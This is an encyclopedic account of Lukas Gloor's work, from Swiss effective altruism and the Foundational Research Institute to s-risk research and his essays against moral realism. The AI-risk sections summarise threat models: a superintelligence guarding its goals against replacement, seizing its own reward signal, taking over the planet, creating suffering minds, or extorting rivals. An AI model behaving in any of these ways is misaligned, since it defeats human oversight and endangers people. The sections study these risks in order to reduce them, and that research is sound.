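# Lukas Gloor: from Swiss effective altruism to the Center on Long-Term Risk

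## Swiss effective altruism and the founding of a research institute, to 2015

Lukas Gloor is a Swiss writer and researcher who works on ethics and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He worked at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a think tank on future suffering that started in 2013 and later took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He is probably best known for helping to define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of an outcome that brings about severe suffering on an astronomical scale. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, takes this wording from a 2016 paper by Gloor and David Althaus. CLR also lists a June 2016 report by Gloor on "fail-safe" measures in AI safety.

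### Effective altruism and suffering-focused ethics

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The name dates from 2011. According to *About CEA*, the founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism coined it while setting up an umbrella organisation for two existing groups, one for people who give to effective charities and one for career advice. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist and one of the movement's Swiss organisers, describes its question as what someone with limited resources should do if they want to do the most good. For a donor, this means comparing charities by how much good each franc does.

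That leaves open what counts as good. Suffering-focused ethics is one family of answers that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Knutsson and Vinding, who hold such views, add that the concern is usually more with severe suffering than with everyday discomfort. Most versions also leave room for other values.

A thought experiment in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) shows how suffering-focused views differ from classical utilitarianism. A traveller has time to visit only one of two planets. On the first, 1,000 beings live in misery, and the traveller can give them the means to live happily. The second is empty, and the traveller can bring 1,000,000 happy beings into existence there. A classical utilitarian adds up the happiness, subtracts the suffering and picks the larger total, and so would choose the empty planet unless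 lifting one being out of misery is worth more than creating a thousand happy ones. On a suffering-focused view, the traveller should go to the inhabited planet.

The reason for choosing the inhabited planet might instead be that its people already exist and the million do not. In the essay's second case, the choice is between 1,000 happy beings becoming miserable and a million new miserable beings coming into existence. The essay predicts that most people would prefer the first outcome, which suggests that merely possible suffering counts in full while merely possible happiness does not. This argument appeals to intuition. A classical utilitarian agrees about the second case and can hold that people's intuitions about the first case are wrong.

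The essay also supports this priority with a thought experiment in which someone can either die painlessly now or accept a week of the worst possible torture in return for forty years of bliss. The essay acknowledges that some people would accept the torture, but argues that this does not settle whether anyone may impose the same bargain on others, since one person would then suffer for another's bliss.

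### Basel and the animals

Caviola gave a talk on effective altruism at the University of St. Gallen in 2012, when the term was about a year old. The main Swiss organisation was the Giordano Bruno Stiftung Schweiz (GBS), an association in Basel and the local chapter of a German secular-humanist foundation. Student groups and small projects clustered around it.

Holly Morgan, a former executive director of the charity The Life You Can Save, visited a camp that this community held in a ski resort and described it in *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*, published by the charity. Her report is undated, but she writes that the term "effective altruism" is less than two years old and lists FRI among the existing Swiss groups, which suggests the second half of 2013. About 30 people came, mostly Swiss. They hiked, sang, and heard talks on personal identity, risk and uncertainty, and the suffering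 of wild animals. Morgan thought the group's biggest success so far was a brief ban on meat in a university cafeteria, which led to 150 newspaper articles and a talk-show appearance. She noticed that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden paid more attention to animal activism than those in English-speaking countries.

The Effective Altruism Foundation, which took over from GBS, reports that about a quarter of spending in 2013 went to Sentience Politics, a project that campaigns for animals through the political system. Most of the rest went to other organisations as grants. In 2014, a doctoral student in law at Basel wrote on the association's blog about animal law and whether animals need rights, according to GBS Schweiz's page *Charlotte Blattner*.

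The Swiss definition of effective altruism included animals as well as people. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, the German parent foundation, ran a joint project with its Swiss chapter, and the foundation's *Effective Altruism* gives the aim as improving "the lives of as many sentient beings as possible". That phrase covers anything that can feel, so it would also include a computer program if one could ever suffer.

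A second association in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland, obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier than GBS, so some large early donors gave to it, and it hired some of the staff. In November 2015 GBS transferred all its activities and money to the new Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), also in Basel, and the second association dissolved that December. The foundation's charter still refers to sentient beings and commits it to evidence-based poverty reduction, less animal suffering, international cooperation and a responsible approach to future technologies. The charter's statement of purpose does not put suffering ahead of happiness.

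EAF ran several projects under one roof. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) asked poker players to donate to effective charities; Caviola, who co-founded the foundation and used to direct it, puts the sum it eventually raised at over $14 million. Sentience Politics went on to launch a national initiative to ban factory farming in Switzerland. FRI did research. Its share of the money was small, as the foundation's figures for itself and its predecessors show:

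| Spending by project | 2014 (CHF) | 2015 (CHF) | Share of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 728,067 | 65.0% |
| Outreach (in 2014: movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 | 11.7% |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 10.0% |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 | 6.7% |
| FRI (in 2014: research) | 29,204 | 72,261 | 6.5% |
| Total | 795,369 | 1,119,338 | 100% |

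The grants slightly distort the spending breakdown, since donors could name the charities they wanted to fund. Excluding grants, FRI accounted for about 18% of 2015 spending. It was still the smallest of the projects, and the animal campaign cost one and a half times as much.

### Brian Tomasik and the turn to AI

Brian Tomasik, an American programmer, probably did the most to set FRI's early direction. He picked up the habit of writing philosophical essays in a school English class in 2003, and the ones he later collected on his website date from 2005 onwards. He writes in *history of this website*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, that before 2006 he was a very ordinary utilitarian in the manner of the philosopher Peter Singer, and thought that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. Then he read David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering,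 and met a friend who believed that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. Over 2006 he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture. Pearce reserved a web domain for him, and in 2008 Tomasik changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". By 2013 it had about 145 unique page views a day.

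The EA Forum's entry *Brian Tomasik* describes him as perhaps the person most responsible for establishing wild animal welfare as a field. It also credits him with making the first explicit case for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the salary.

Tomasik (2011) extended the same concern to the far future in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he first wrote in December 2011 and revised until 2019. He argued that if civilisation spreads from Earth into space, total suffering will more likely rise than fall, and that human values may not even shape the expansion. Many people care a great deal about humanity's survival and spread, so he proposed that those worried about suffering let them pursue it, rather than fight space travel, and ask in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

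This partly explains how a circle that had campaigned over a cafeteria menu came to work on AI. If every sentient being counts, so do wild animals, which vastly outnumber farmed ones. If numbers matter, so do beings who might live later, since they could outnumber everything alive today. And if human values might not steer that future, it is urgent to ask what will, and advanced AI is an obvious candidate. This argument is a reconstruction from what these people wrote and funded; no founding document sets it out in this order. Each step takes more guesswork than the one before. Activists can see within a week whether a canteen has stopped serving meat, but nobody can check a forecast about space colonisation. A person could care deeply about wild animals and still doubt that research in 2013 would change anything so distant.

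FRI began in the summer of 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a secondary source, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July to name an organisation that would research future suffering, and he left Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. Tomasik writes only that he "helped to start" the institute in the short biography *Brian Tomasik*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's team page lists two co-founders, Caviola and Jonas Vollmer, who had degrees in medicine and economics and was later the institute's co-executive director. None of these sources lists Gloor as a founder.

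Work on animals continued alongside the new work on AI. GBS Schweiz's page *Brian Tomasik* introduces him as FRI's director, working on how to steer new technologies, especially AI, onto ethically safer paths. Directly below is a February 2015 interview with him about how to help animals in the wild. That July, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that funds research on AI risk, announced its first round of AI safety grants. One of the recipients was Kaj Sotala, who was at FRI according to the timeline.

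### Gloor's part

There are few records of Gloor himself from these years. He has said on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he is originally from Switzerland. The earliest piece of his writing found for this report is an essay unrelated to AI, which he posted on the forum on 26 March 2015.

Gloor wrote *Room for Other Things* (2015) for people whom effective altruism makes miserable. Many of them came to the movement through Singer's drowning child argument: if you would ruin your clothes to save a child from a pond, you should also give up the price of the clothes to save a child abroad. The argument still applies after each donation, because there is always another child to save, and every hour of rest could instead go towards saving lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams had objected that a morality of this kind alienates people from their own projects. Gloor recalled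 that when he first read Williams, "a few years ago", he already considered himself an effective altruist and found the objection unimpressive, because making the world better was his project. He later decided he had overestimated how similar other people were to him.

Gloor answered by treating effective altruism as a choice rather than an external obligation. He suggested that readers identify their goals by imagining they could reshape themselves and the world without limit, and noting what they would change. They would then imagine that their power was limited and see which changes they would keep. The result approximates their goals and the weight of each. Gloor saw no contradiction in having altruism as a goal alongside children or a job one loves. He thought even someone whose only goal is altruism should not measure themselves against what he called a perfect utilitarian robot, since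 a human who gives up everything else may soon be unable to work at all. Much of his advice was practical, such as setting a yearly budget for charity so that a trip to the grocery store stops being a moral dilemma.

One commenter thought this was an elaborate excuse. If effective altruism is good, the commenter argued, then effort put into other goals is worse than effort put into it, even when the person cannot change, just as death is bad even when no one can prevent it. The commenter assumes that a person's goals can fall short of a standard outside them, and Gloor disagrees. He wrote that having several goals is fine "as long as the person herself is fine with it", and called his framing philosophically correct, though he did little in the essay to defend it. Another drawback of the framing is that it gives people who have no wish to help no reason to do so. Gloor returned to these questions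 at much greater length in his later work on moral anti-realism. CLR's website now has a citation entry for *Room for Other Things*, so the institute came to count it as its own work.

In the essay, Gloor also describes how he got involved. He found LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, and Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, and could not stop reading and arguing. He wrote that this took no effort and that he thought about these topics most of the time because he enjoyed it. Anthis recalls in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* that most of Felicifia's community had moved to social media by around 2011 or 2012, so Gloor may well have been reading Felicifia before FRI existed.

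Tomasik was an active contributor to Felicifia for most of its history, so Gloor probably came across his arguments there. The two men shared an institute and its purpose, but how much Gloor took from Tomasik's arguments is harder to establish. No known account by either man describes Tomasik's influence on Gloor or any dispute between them in these years.

By late 2015 Gloor had some standing at FRI. The institute wanted to hire a researcher, ideally full-time and in Switzerland, to study the paths AI might take, technological forecasting and other questions about the far future, with the aim of reducing suffering. Candidates could ask Tomasik or Gloor whether they were suitable. The team already knew most applicants for its jobs, and most employees had started as volunteers. The public record does not show whether Gloor had also started that way, when he joined or what his title was.

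In 2016 EAF's board had CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations to divide among its projects. After weighing donors' preferences and its own view of what was most effective, it gave half to FRI and about a tenth to Sentience Politics.

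## Research on AI and large-scale suffering, 2016 to 2018

Between June and December 2016, Gloor wrote or co-wrote four pieces for FRI. A journal article and an essay on happiness followed in 2017. Most of this work deals with the danger that advanced AI might fill space with minds that suffer, which would be worse than killing everyone.

### S-risk and extinction risk

Gloor wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) with David Althaus, a researcher from the same circle who also commented on three of Gloor's other papers. The essay does not separate Althaus's contribution from Gloor's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or do lasting and drastic damage to its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected that this groups extinction with futures full of suffering,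 which many people would consider worse.

The version now online, from August 2019, defines an s-risk as a risk of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to expected future suffering. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) instead used a fixed threshold: severe suffering that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. The difference matters for very large populations. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could meet the 2017 definition even if only a tiny share of its citizens were unhappy, but it would meet the later one only if their suffering made up a sizeable part of all the suffering expected.

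An s-risk need not be an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Civilisation flourishes in that future, but the suffering exceeds anything in history. A virus that painlessly killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering, while a civilisation permanently locked into misery would involve both.

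Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets on the future. A few tickets lead to utopia, others to great happiness with some serious suffering, and some to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the lottery is attractive depends on how much happiness someone thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. For people who think a lot is needed, they recommended reducing the number of terrible tickets and cooperating closely with people working to prevent extinction.

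### Fail-safe AI safety

Gloor had already applied this thinking to AI that June, in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016). Ordinary AI safety work aims at an excellent outcome, and he thought this required several things to go right together. The right people must build the first AI that gains a decisive lead, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory account of which values to give it, and avoid various mistakes that are hard to foresee. If any of this goes wrong, the project fails, but failures can differ enormously in how much suffering they involve. One AI might kill everyone and cover the galaxy with lifeless factories, while another might use minds that can suffer to run the factories.

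The builders might control the AI and give it bad goals, such as giving every living person, including sadists, a galaxy to rule without restrictions. They might try to give it good goals and narrowly fail, so that it fills the universe with miserable creatures that were meant to be happy. Or they might lose control altogether. An AI with goals unrelated to people could still create suffering as a by-product, in robot workers, in simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient animals, or in a war with another civilisation.

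Gloor argued that an AI with a modest goal could cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. Crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, he compared the "paperclip maximiser", a standard thought experiment in the field about an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips, with an AI whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe. The maximiser has reason to run few simulations, because they use matter that could become paperclips. The protector has no better use for a galaxy than building defences and researching possible threats, and it would cause more suffering than the maximiser if that research involved sentient minds. Gloor thought AI systems that learn from rewards might end up like the protector, because one that seized control of its own reward signal would then only need to guard it.

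He argued that ruling out a few terrible outcomes may be much easier than achieving one highly specific good one. Hardly anyone was working on this, since other researchers were aiming for the best outcome. People with very different moral views could also support the work, or at least would not object to it. The claim that it is easier is the weakest part of the argument. Gloor gave no example of a safeguard that had proved easier to build than a full solution, and he acknowledged that it would be hard to persuade a team careless enough to lose control of its AI to install a safeguard.

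Most of the measures he proposed are research topics. Researchers could first tackle the errors behind the worst near misses, so that later progress in safety is less likely to produce them. They could identify which approaches to AI would fail most horribly and develop ways to interrupt or shut down those systems. They could give an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. Early experiments could use "dummy goals" that are easy to program and would do comparatively little harm if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful. Outside the fail-safe category, he suggested spreading concern for unusual minds and funding the AI safety project with the best values. He supported work on particular kinds of AI only if it did not speed up their development.

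Gloor credited Tomasik with the central idea. Gloor originally subtitled the report "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention"; the later version has the milder "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose advanced AI can turn out in one of three ways. All the figures here are invented.

| Outcome | Chance | Units of suffering | Chance × suffering |
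|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary failure | 85% | 10 | 8.5 |
| Worst failure | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected suffering | | | 58.5 |

An alignment project, which tries to give AI the right goals, raises the chance of full success from 10% to 20%. Both kinds of failure become proportionally less likely, and expected suffering falls to 52. A fail-safe project at the same cost leaves the chance of success at 10% but turns one in five of the worst failures into ordinary ones. This shifts only one percentage point of probability, a tenth as much as the alignment project, but expected suffering falls further, to 48.6.

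Here, the worst failure is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one. If it were less than 23.5 times as bad, the alignment project would be the better option instead.

Expected suffering also depends on where the alignment project's ten points come from. If all ten came from ordinary failure, and the project also turned one more point of ordinary failure into the worst kind, expected suffering would rise to 67.4. Gloor took this possibility seriously because a near miss in alignment may cause more suffering than an AI with unrelated goals.

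The sum so far leaves out happiness. Suppose full success also contains 10,000 units of it. For someone who counts a unit of happiness as equal to a unit of suffering, this adds 1,000 to the value of the alignment project, far more than the fail-safe project's lead of 3.4. The fail-safe project stays ahead only for someone who gives happiness less than about one three-hundredth of the weight of suffering.

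### Superintelligence as cause and cure

In December 2016, Gloor argued in *Altruists should prioritize artificial intelligence* that people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI, which he called "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future. Laws and institutions change or collapse, so the good they do fades. A superintelligence (an AI far smarter than human experts at nearly everything), however, would have reason to protect its goals, because it could not achieve them if someone replaced them. It might keep them for millions of years. Almost any goal would also give it reason to gather resources, most of which are in space. Gloor gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to minimise spam email. Its surest plan would be to take over the planet and kill anyone who might interfere.

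In the essay, Gloor cited a survey of leading AI researchers whose median answers put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. As evidence of progress, he pointed to DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go. In a January 2018 note on the Center on Long-Term Risk page, he added AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi in less than a day each. The argument for AI as a lever depends on an AI gaining lasting control with stable goals, not on those dates. The warning about suffering also depends on minds on computers being able to suffer.

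Kaj Sotala, Gloor's Finnish colleague at FRI, was the lead author of the 2017 article, which appeared in *Informatica*. He had already published a survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk and work on how an AI might learn human values. The article's section on how a superintelligence might cause suffering reprints material from Gloor's earlier work. Sotala and Gloor claimed that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

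Sotala and Gloor began their argument about severity with a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being incontinent, bedridden or dependent on a feeding tube as worse than dying. They argued that a civilisation could also end up in a state worse than its own extinction. Their claim about probability has less support. They described possible routes to astronomical suffering and pointed to precedents such as factory farming and the slave trade, but did not estimate how likely either s-risks or extinction might be. They made a case that s-risks are possible, but the claim that s-risks and extinction are comparably likely remains a judgement.

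Some routes to large-scale suffering don't require superintelligence. Competition could fill the economy with digital copies of human workers, and nobody knows whether happy copies would be the most productive. People could run games with sentient characters created only to be hurt. A superintelligence adds further routes. If pain is an efficient way to steer behaviour, as its evolution suggests, an AI might build it into its worker programs. It might simulate people to study them, or create suffering minds to extort a rival that cares about suffering. It might also learn flawed human values. Sotala and Gloor gave the example of people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values from such people could treat propriety as more important than preventing pain.

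Sotala and Gloor supported general alignment research, with fail-safe measures added, because a superintelligence with humane goals and no rivals could stop destructive competition, prevent cruelty and avoid building workers that suffer. They warned that if an AI had the most obvious backup goal, reducing suffering, rival AIs could control it by threatening to create more. They also discussed AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of what people value, because a small error that swapped a plus and a minus could make it pursue the opposite of all those values.

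### Whether the scenarios are too speculative

Each of these routes involves guesses about consciousness and distant technology, so a sceptic may reasonably refuse to plan around them. Althaus and Gloor answered that only one route has to come true. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. But the routes are not independent, because most of them are possible only if digital minds can suffer. Althaus and Gloor admitted in a footnote that the argument from many routes applies to accidental happiness too. They replied that for anyone who gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, the harms of a future that nobody steers are still more likely to outweigh its benefits.

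To argue that digital suffering is possible, Gloor imagined an exact computer copy of a human brain in a robot body, pleading that it is conscious. He asked how certain anyone could be that this was a facade. He also argued that several leading theories of mind leave room for consciousness on a computer. This makes it hard to confidently rule out digital consciousness, but it is little evidence about programs that work nothing like a brain.

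Critics can also object that the argument lets enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes an extreme example from one anonymous expert, who allowed for AI systems that can suffer "in the 0.0001% case" and warned of suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming combined. At one in a million, the warning depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes. Gloor had answered the objection in 2016 by arguing that smarter-than-human AI and space colonisation fit known physics, and that it would be a big surprise if either proved impossible. That is a fair answer for those two steps, but it does not quantify the suffering that might follow.

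Vinding (2018), who shares Gloor's moral concern with suffering, also questioned whether altruists should prioritize AI. *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* quotes Gloor's December essay paragraph by paragraph to show where Vinding disagrees. Accepting Gloor's ethics therefore does not by itself settle whether AI is the right cause.

Recent authors still raise the concern, though some no longer tie it to a takeover by a superintelligence. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes billions or even trillions of sentient AIs that people put to work because they wrongly assume the systems feel nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Althaus and Gloor on s-risks in an optional note. It treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk, although Althaus and Gloor had wanted to separate the two. DiGiovanni divides s-risks by cause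 into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm and natural processes.

### The ethics behind the priority

Even someone who accepts the scenarios may think other risks matter more, and Gloor's moral essays address this view. He wrote the August 2016 case for suffering-focused ethics with Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher. The essay, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, presents several separate intuitions, so readers who reject one may still accept another. They include the intuitions behind the two planets and the week of torture, and the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering.

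*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) develops the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering into a theory of what makes experiences good or bad. On this view, an experience is as good as it can be if the person has no craving to change it. Gloor asks readers to imagine lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning. They could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of their lives if they first walked through the cold for a minute, but they wouldn't remember it afterwards. Gloor thinks staying in bed is perfectly fine. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is good in itself, would say the person who stays has missed something.

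The theory implies that dreamless sleep is as good as the greatest joy, which many people will find hard to believe. The bed example may only show that comfortable people are reluctant to move. Gloor replied that tranquilism is only about the value of experiences and leaves room for other values. As a moral anti-realist, he thought one person could make pleasure a goal in life and another could have different goals without either being mistaken. He posted the essay as a draft that he planned to submit to a philosophy journal.

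Several philosophers have challenged this family of views, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes replies to Gustafsson, Chappell, Mogensen and MacAskill. Perhaps the hardest objection for work on AI appears in Tomasik's *Is my suffering focus a bias* (Reducing Suffering). The worst human suffering can be much more intense than the best human pleasure, but this biological asymmetry need not hold for artificial minds. Shulman had argued that if happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce, even a weak preference for happiness could leave the future with more happiness than suffering. Gloor granted that evolution may have favored limits on bliss more than limits on pain, since an animal that could make itself blissful at will would stop looking for food. He still thought the asymmetry might lie in the nature of suffering itself,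 and regarded the question as open.

In 2018 Gloor called a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. As a rough threshold, he suggested that a view qualifies if it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. For such views, he thought preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics looked unpromising. He guessed that these catastrophes had an 80 to 93% chance of delaying space colonisation rather than preventing it, so averting them would make colonisation and its risks somewhat more likely. Gloor thought AI alignment work was probably beneficial, especially if researchers guarded against near misses. He also said that people with downside-focused values should not increase the risk of extinction.

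One reply is that we should save humanity first and let wiser descendants settle the ethics. Gloor thought this argument had some force, but that it depended on the kind of future in which s-risks are smallest. In his view, careful and compassionate people would avoid most of the suffering anyway if they ended up in charge, so the danger lies in futures where they never gain control.

He recommended looking for work that people on both sides would value, such as AI safety work that takes special care to avoid the worst failures. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a later post on the EA Forum, likewise presents s-risk reduction as a goal that people who are not especially suffering-focused can share. People who agree that these futures would be terrible may still disagree about how much effort to take from other causes. Knutsson (2025) discusses these trade-offs in *Ethical analysis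 of purported risks and disasters*, including cases where reducing one risk increases another.

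## The Center on Long-Term Risk and the case against moral realism, 2018 to 2022

In late 2019 FRI moved from Berlin to London, and around the same time it renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Gloor was one of the managers of the CLR Fund, which makes grants for work on reducing s-risks, until Emery Cooper replaced him in 2021.

Gloor's longest work from these years is a series of nine forum posts against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. CLR funded at least the first and third posts. When he introduced the finished series in *Moral Anti-Realism* (Gloor, 2022), a reader said it was as long as a book and suggested publishing it more formally.

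Gloor's interest in the subject came partly from animal advocacy. He noticed that some moral arguments moved certain people but seemed irrelevant to others. He had always thought of ethics as making the world better for every being that matters, while many others thought of it as rules people could agree on to live together. For a long time he assumed that one side had misunderstood what morality was, but he later thought they might be answering different questions.

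| Post | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What moral realism is | About May 2018 |
| 2 | Why realists and anti-realists disagree | By 14 June 2020 |
| 3 | Against irreducible normativity | By 14 June 2020 |
| 4 | The wager on realism | 14 June 2020 |
| 5 | A dialogue on metaethical fanaticism | 14 to 24 June 2020 |
| 6 | Moral uncertainty | 25 January 2022 |
| 7 | Hedonism | 25 January to 3 February 2022 |
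| 8 | Life goals | 3 February 2022 |
| 9 | Reflection and idealized values | 3 February to 2 April 2022 |

The ranges are based on references between the posts and on CLR's entry for Gloor's *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, which lists the first five posts and is dated 24 June 2020. The date of the first post is an estimate based on its bibliography. Gloor revised the first four posts in January 2022, just before he resumed the series.

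### Realism worthy of the name

Philosophers call many views "moral realism", and some would make little practical difference if true. One of Gloor's examples is the American philosopher Peter Railton's view that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, and that morality considers impartially what is good for everyone. Gloor agreed that this rules out some moral views as plainly wrong. But it doesn't settle whether creating new happy people is good, or what someone with conflicting desires really wants. He reserved the phrase "moral realism worthy of the name" for views that would affect what altruists do, and he described two.

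One is irreducible normativity, the view that there are facts about what we have reason to do that can't be restated in terms of wants, happiness or anything else. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony, which he thought was true even for a creature that doesn't mind agony.

Gloor called the other "One Compelling Axiology". An axiology is a theory of value that can rank outcomes from better to worse. Gloor would accept this kind of realism if nearly all philosophically inclined people, reflecting in ideal conditions, reached the same detailed view of what doing good for others means. Those conditions include extra lifetimes to think in, history's great moral philosophers brought back to life, and a superintelligent adviser. The shared view would have to specify which beings count and how to value lives that don't exist yet.

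A realist commenter asked why Gloor's criteria for moral realism were so demanding, arguing that if everyone accepted a principle as simple as "reduce unnecessary suffering", it would already condemn much of what people do. Gloor conceded that his criteria might be a bit too strict, but he still thought that realism about so vague a principle would be rather trivial.

### The argument from evolution

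Against irreducible normativity, Gloor used an argument that the philosopher Sharon Street had developed. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped our moral intuitions, including the feeling that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks.
2. Selection favoured intuitions that helped our ancestors survive, reproduce and cooperate, and it would have done so whether or not the intuitions were true.
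3. Irreducible moral facts, if there are any, had no influence on which intuitions were useful. If they had acted on our brains, we could presumably describe that effect in physical terms, and the facts would no longer be irreducible.
4. So if our intuitions match these facts, they match by luck, and having the intuitions is no evidence for the facts.

The argument doesn't apply to naturalist realism. If goodness simply is pleasant experience, for instance, evolution easily explains why animals value it. Gloor didn't regard the argument as decisive even against the forms of realism it does target.

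The first premise is partly empirical, and a commenter who knew the research thought Gloor had accepted it too quickly. The evidence that moral thinking evolved as a distinct capacity is weak. In surveys, most people treat some moral questions, such as murder, as objective and others, such as abortion, as relative. If culture produces much of the feeling of objectivity, evolution alone can't explain it away. Gloor answered that this field was new to him.

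Realists object more generally that the argument proves too much. Selection shaped all our thinking, including the thinking that produced the theory of evolution, so the argument would cast doubt on that theory too. An anti-realist can reply that accuracy often helped people survive, since those who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge left fewer children. But this reply hardly covers higher mathematics or philosophy, where our ancestors gained nothing by being right and people still trust careful reasoning. The philosopher William FitzPatrick argues that evolution needed only to give us general intelligence, which people then applied to moral questions as they did to others. If he is right, step 4 fails, because moral knowledge would come from reasoning and not from luck. Realists still have to explain how reasoning could reach facts that have no effects, but philosophers of mathematics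 face a similar puzzle, and few people reject arithmetic because of it.

### Whether the concept means anything

Gloor also doubted that irreducible normativity was a meaningful idea. He invented "super-reasons", which would mean that we ought to do certain things, although nobody knows which. There might be a super-reason to clap three times every Friday, for example. Nobody has cause to care about super-reasons, since they may have nothing to do with kindness or anything else people value.

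Realists say their reasons are nothing like this, and they usually point to examples nobody disputes, such as Parfit's agony. Anti-realists can accept those examples, so the examples don't show what realism adds. To go beyond them, a realist needs a way to tell which disputed moral claims are true. Gloor thought anyone with such a method would already have a moral theory, or at least the means to derive one.

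Parfit had answered a related criticism from the philosopher Stephen Darwall by saying, in effect, that Darwall lacked Parfit's concept of a reason. Someone who believes that a fact gives them a decisive reason to act can see why they might want to act on it. Parfit also thought that nobody can helpfully define time or consciousness in other words, and few people conclude that those concepts are empty. Neither side has many further arguments to offer the other. Gloor admitted that he might not have refuted every version of the idea, and called his conclusion somewhat unsatisfactory.

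Some people would act as if irreducibly normative facts existed even if they thought it unlikely, because they believe nothing would matter otherwise. In *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, Gloor (2020) argued that this reasoning works only on people already attached to the idea of such facts. Someone who relieves pain because pain is awful has the same motive whether or not moral realism is true.

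### Reasons for belief

Anti-realism may also undermine itself. If there are no irreducible facts about what anyone ought to do, there are presumably none about what anyone ought to believe. Then it isn't true that anyone ought to believe in evolution because of the fossils, or to accept Gloor's arguments, however good they are. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau use this kind of link to defend moral realism. On their argument, people who need facts about what the evidence supports shouldn't reject moral facts merely for being strange.

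Gloor granted that his position has no justification by realist standards, but he rejected those standards. He continued to trust logic and observation and to look for beliefs that fit together, and he treated these as starting points that need no further support. This is consistent, but it limits how he can criticize someone who, for example, trusts dreams over observation. Gloor can say that this person will make bad predictions and that he doesn't want to reason that way, but he can't say that they ought to reason differently in a sense that binds them regardless of their own standards. To a realist, that leaves out something obvious. Gloor would probably answer that the extra "ought" wouldn't persuade the dreamer anyway.

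### Life goals

Gloor thought perhaps the best argument for anti-realism was that people can reason about morality satisfactorily without realism, so much of his case depends on the alternative he offers. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor (2022) defined a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". A terminal objective is one the person wants for its own sake. Someone with an optimizing mindset guards the goal against change, pursues it in every part of life and looks for better ways to reach it. A doctor who cares about saving lives on the ward, but never considers it when planning a career or donating money, has what Gloor called a life plan. Many people have only life plans, and he considered life goals optional.

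The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo questioned the part about guarding the goal. He argued that most people with serious goals wouldn't mind if honest conversations with someone they loved led them to change those goals. Gloor said this made sense and suggested that a life goal could include a clause permitting such changes.

In Gloor's account, people choose life goals much as they choose a career or weekend plans. Someone deciding between skiing and staying at home imagines both and redescribes them until one feels right. If they settle on skiing, they come to see staying home as "lazy and boring" rather than "warm and cozy". Gloor holds that no single choice is correct for everyone. A realist will object that choosing between cruelty and kindness is not like choosing between skiing and staying home, and the comparison doesn't show that it is. Gloor acknowledged that the post contains no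 direct normative arguments and relies on his earlier ones against realism.

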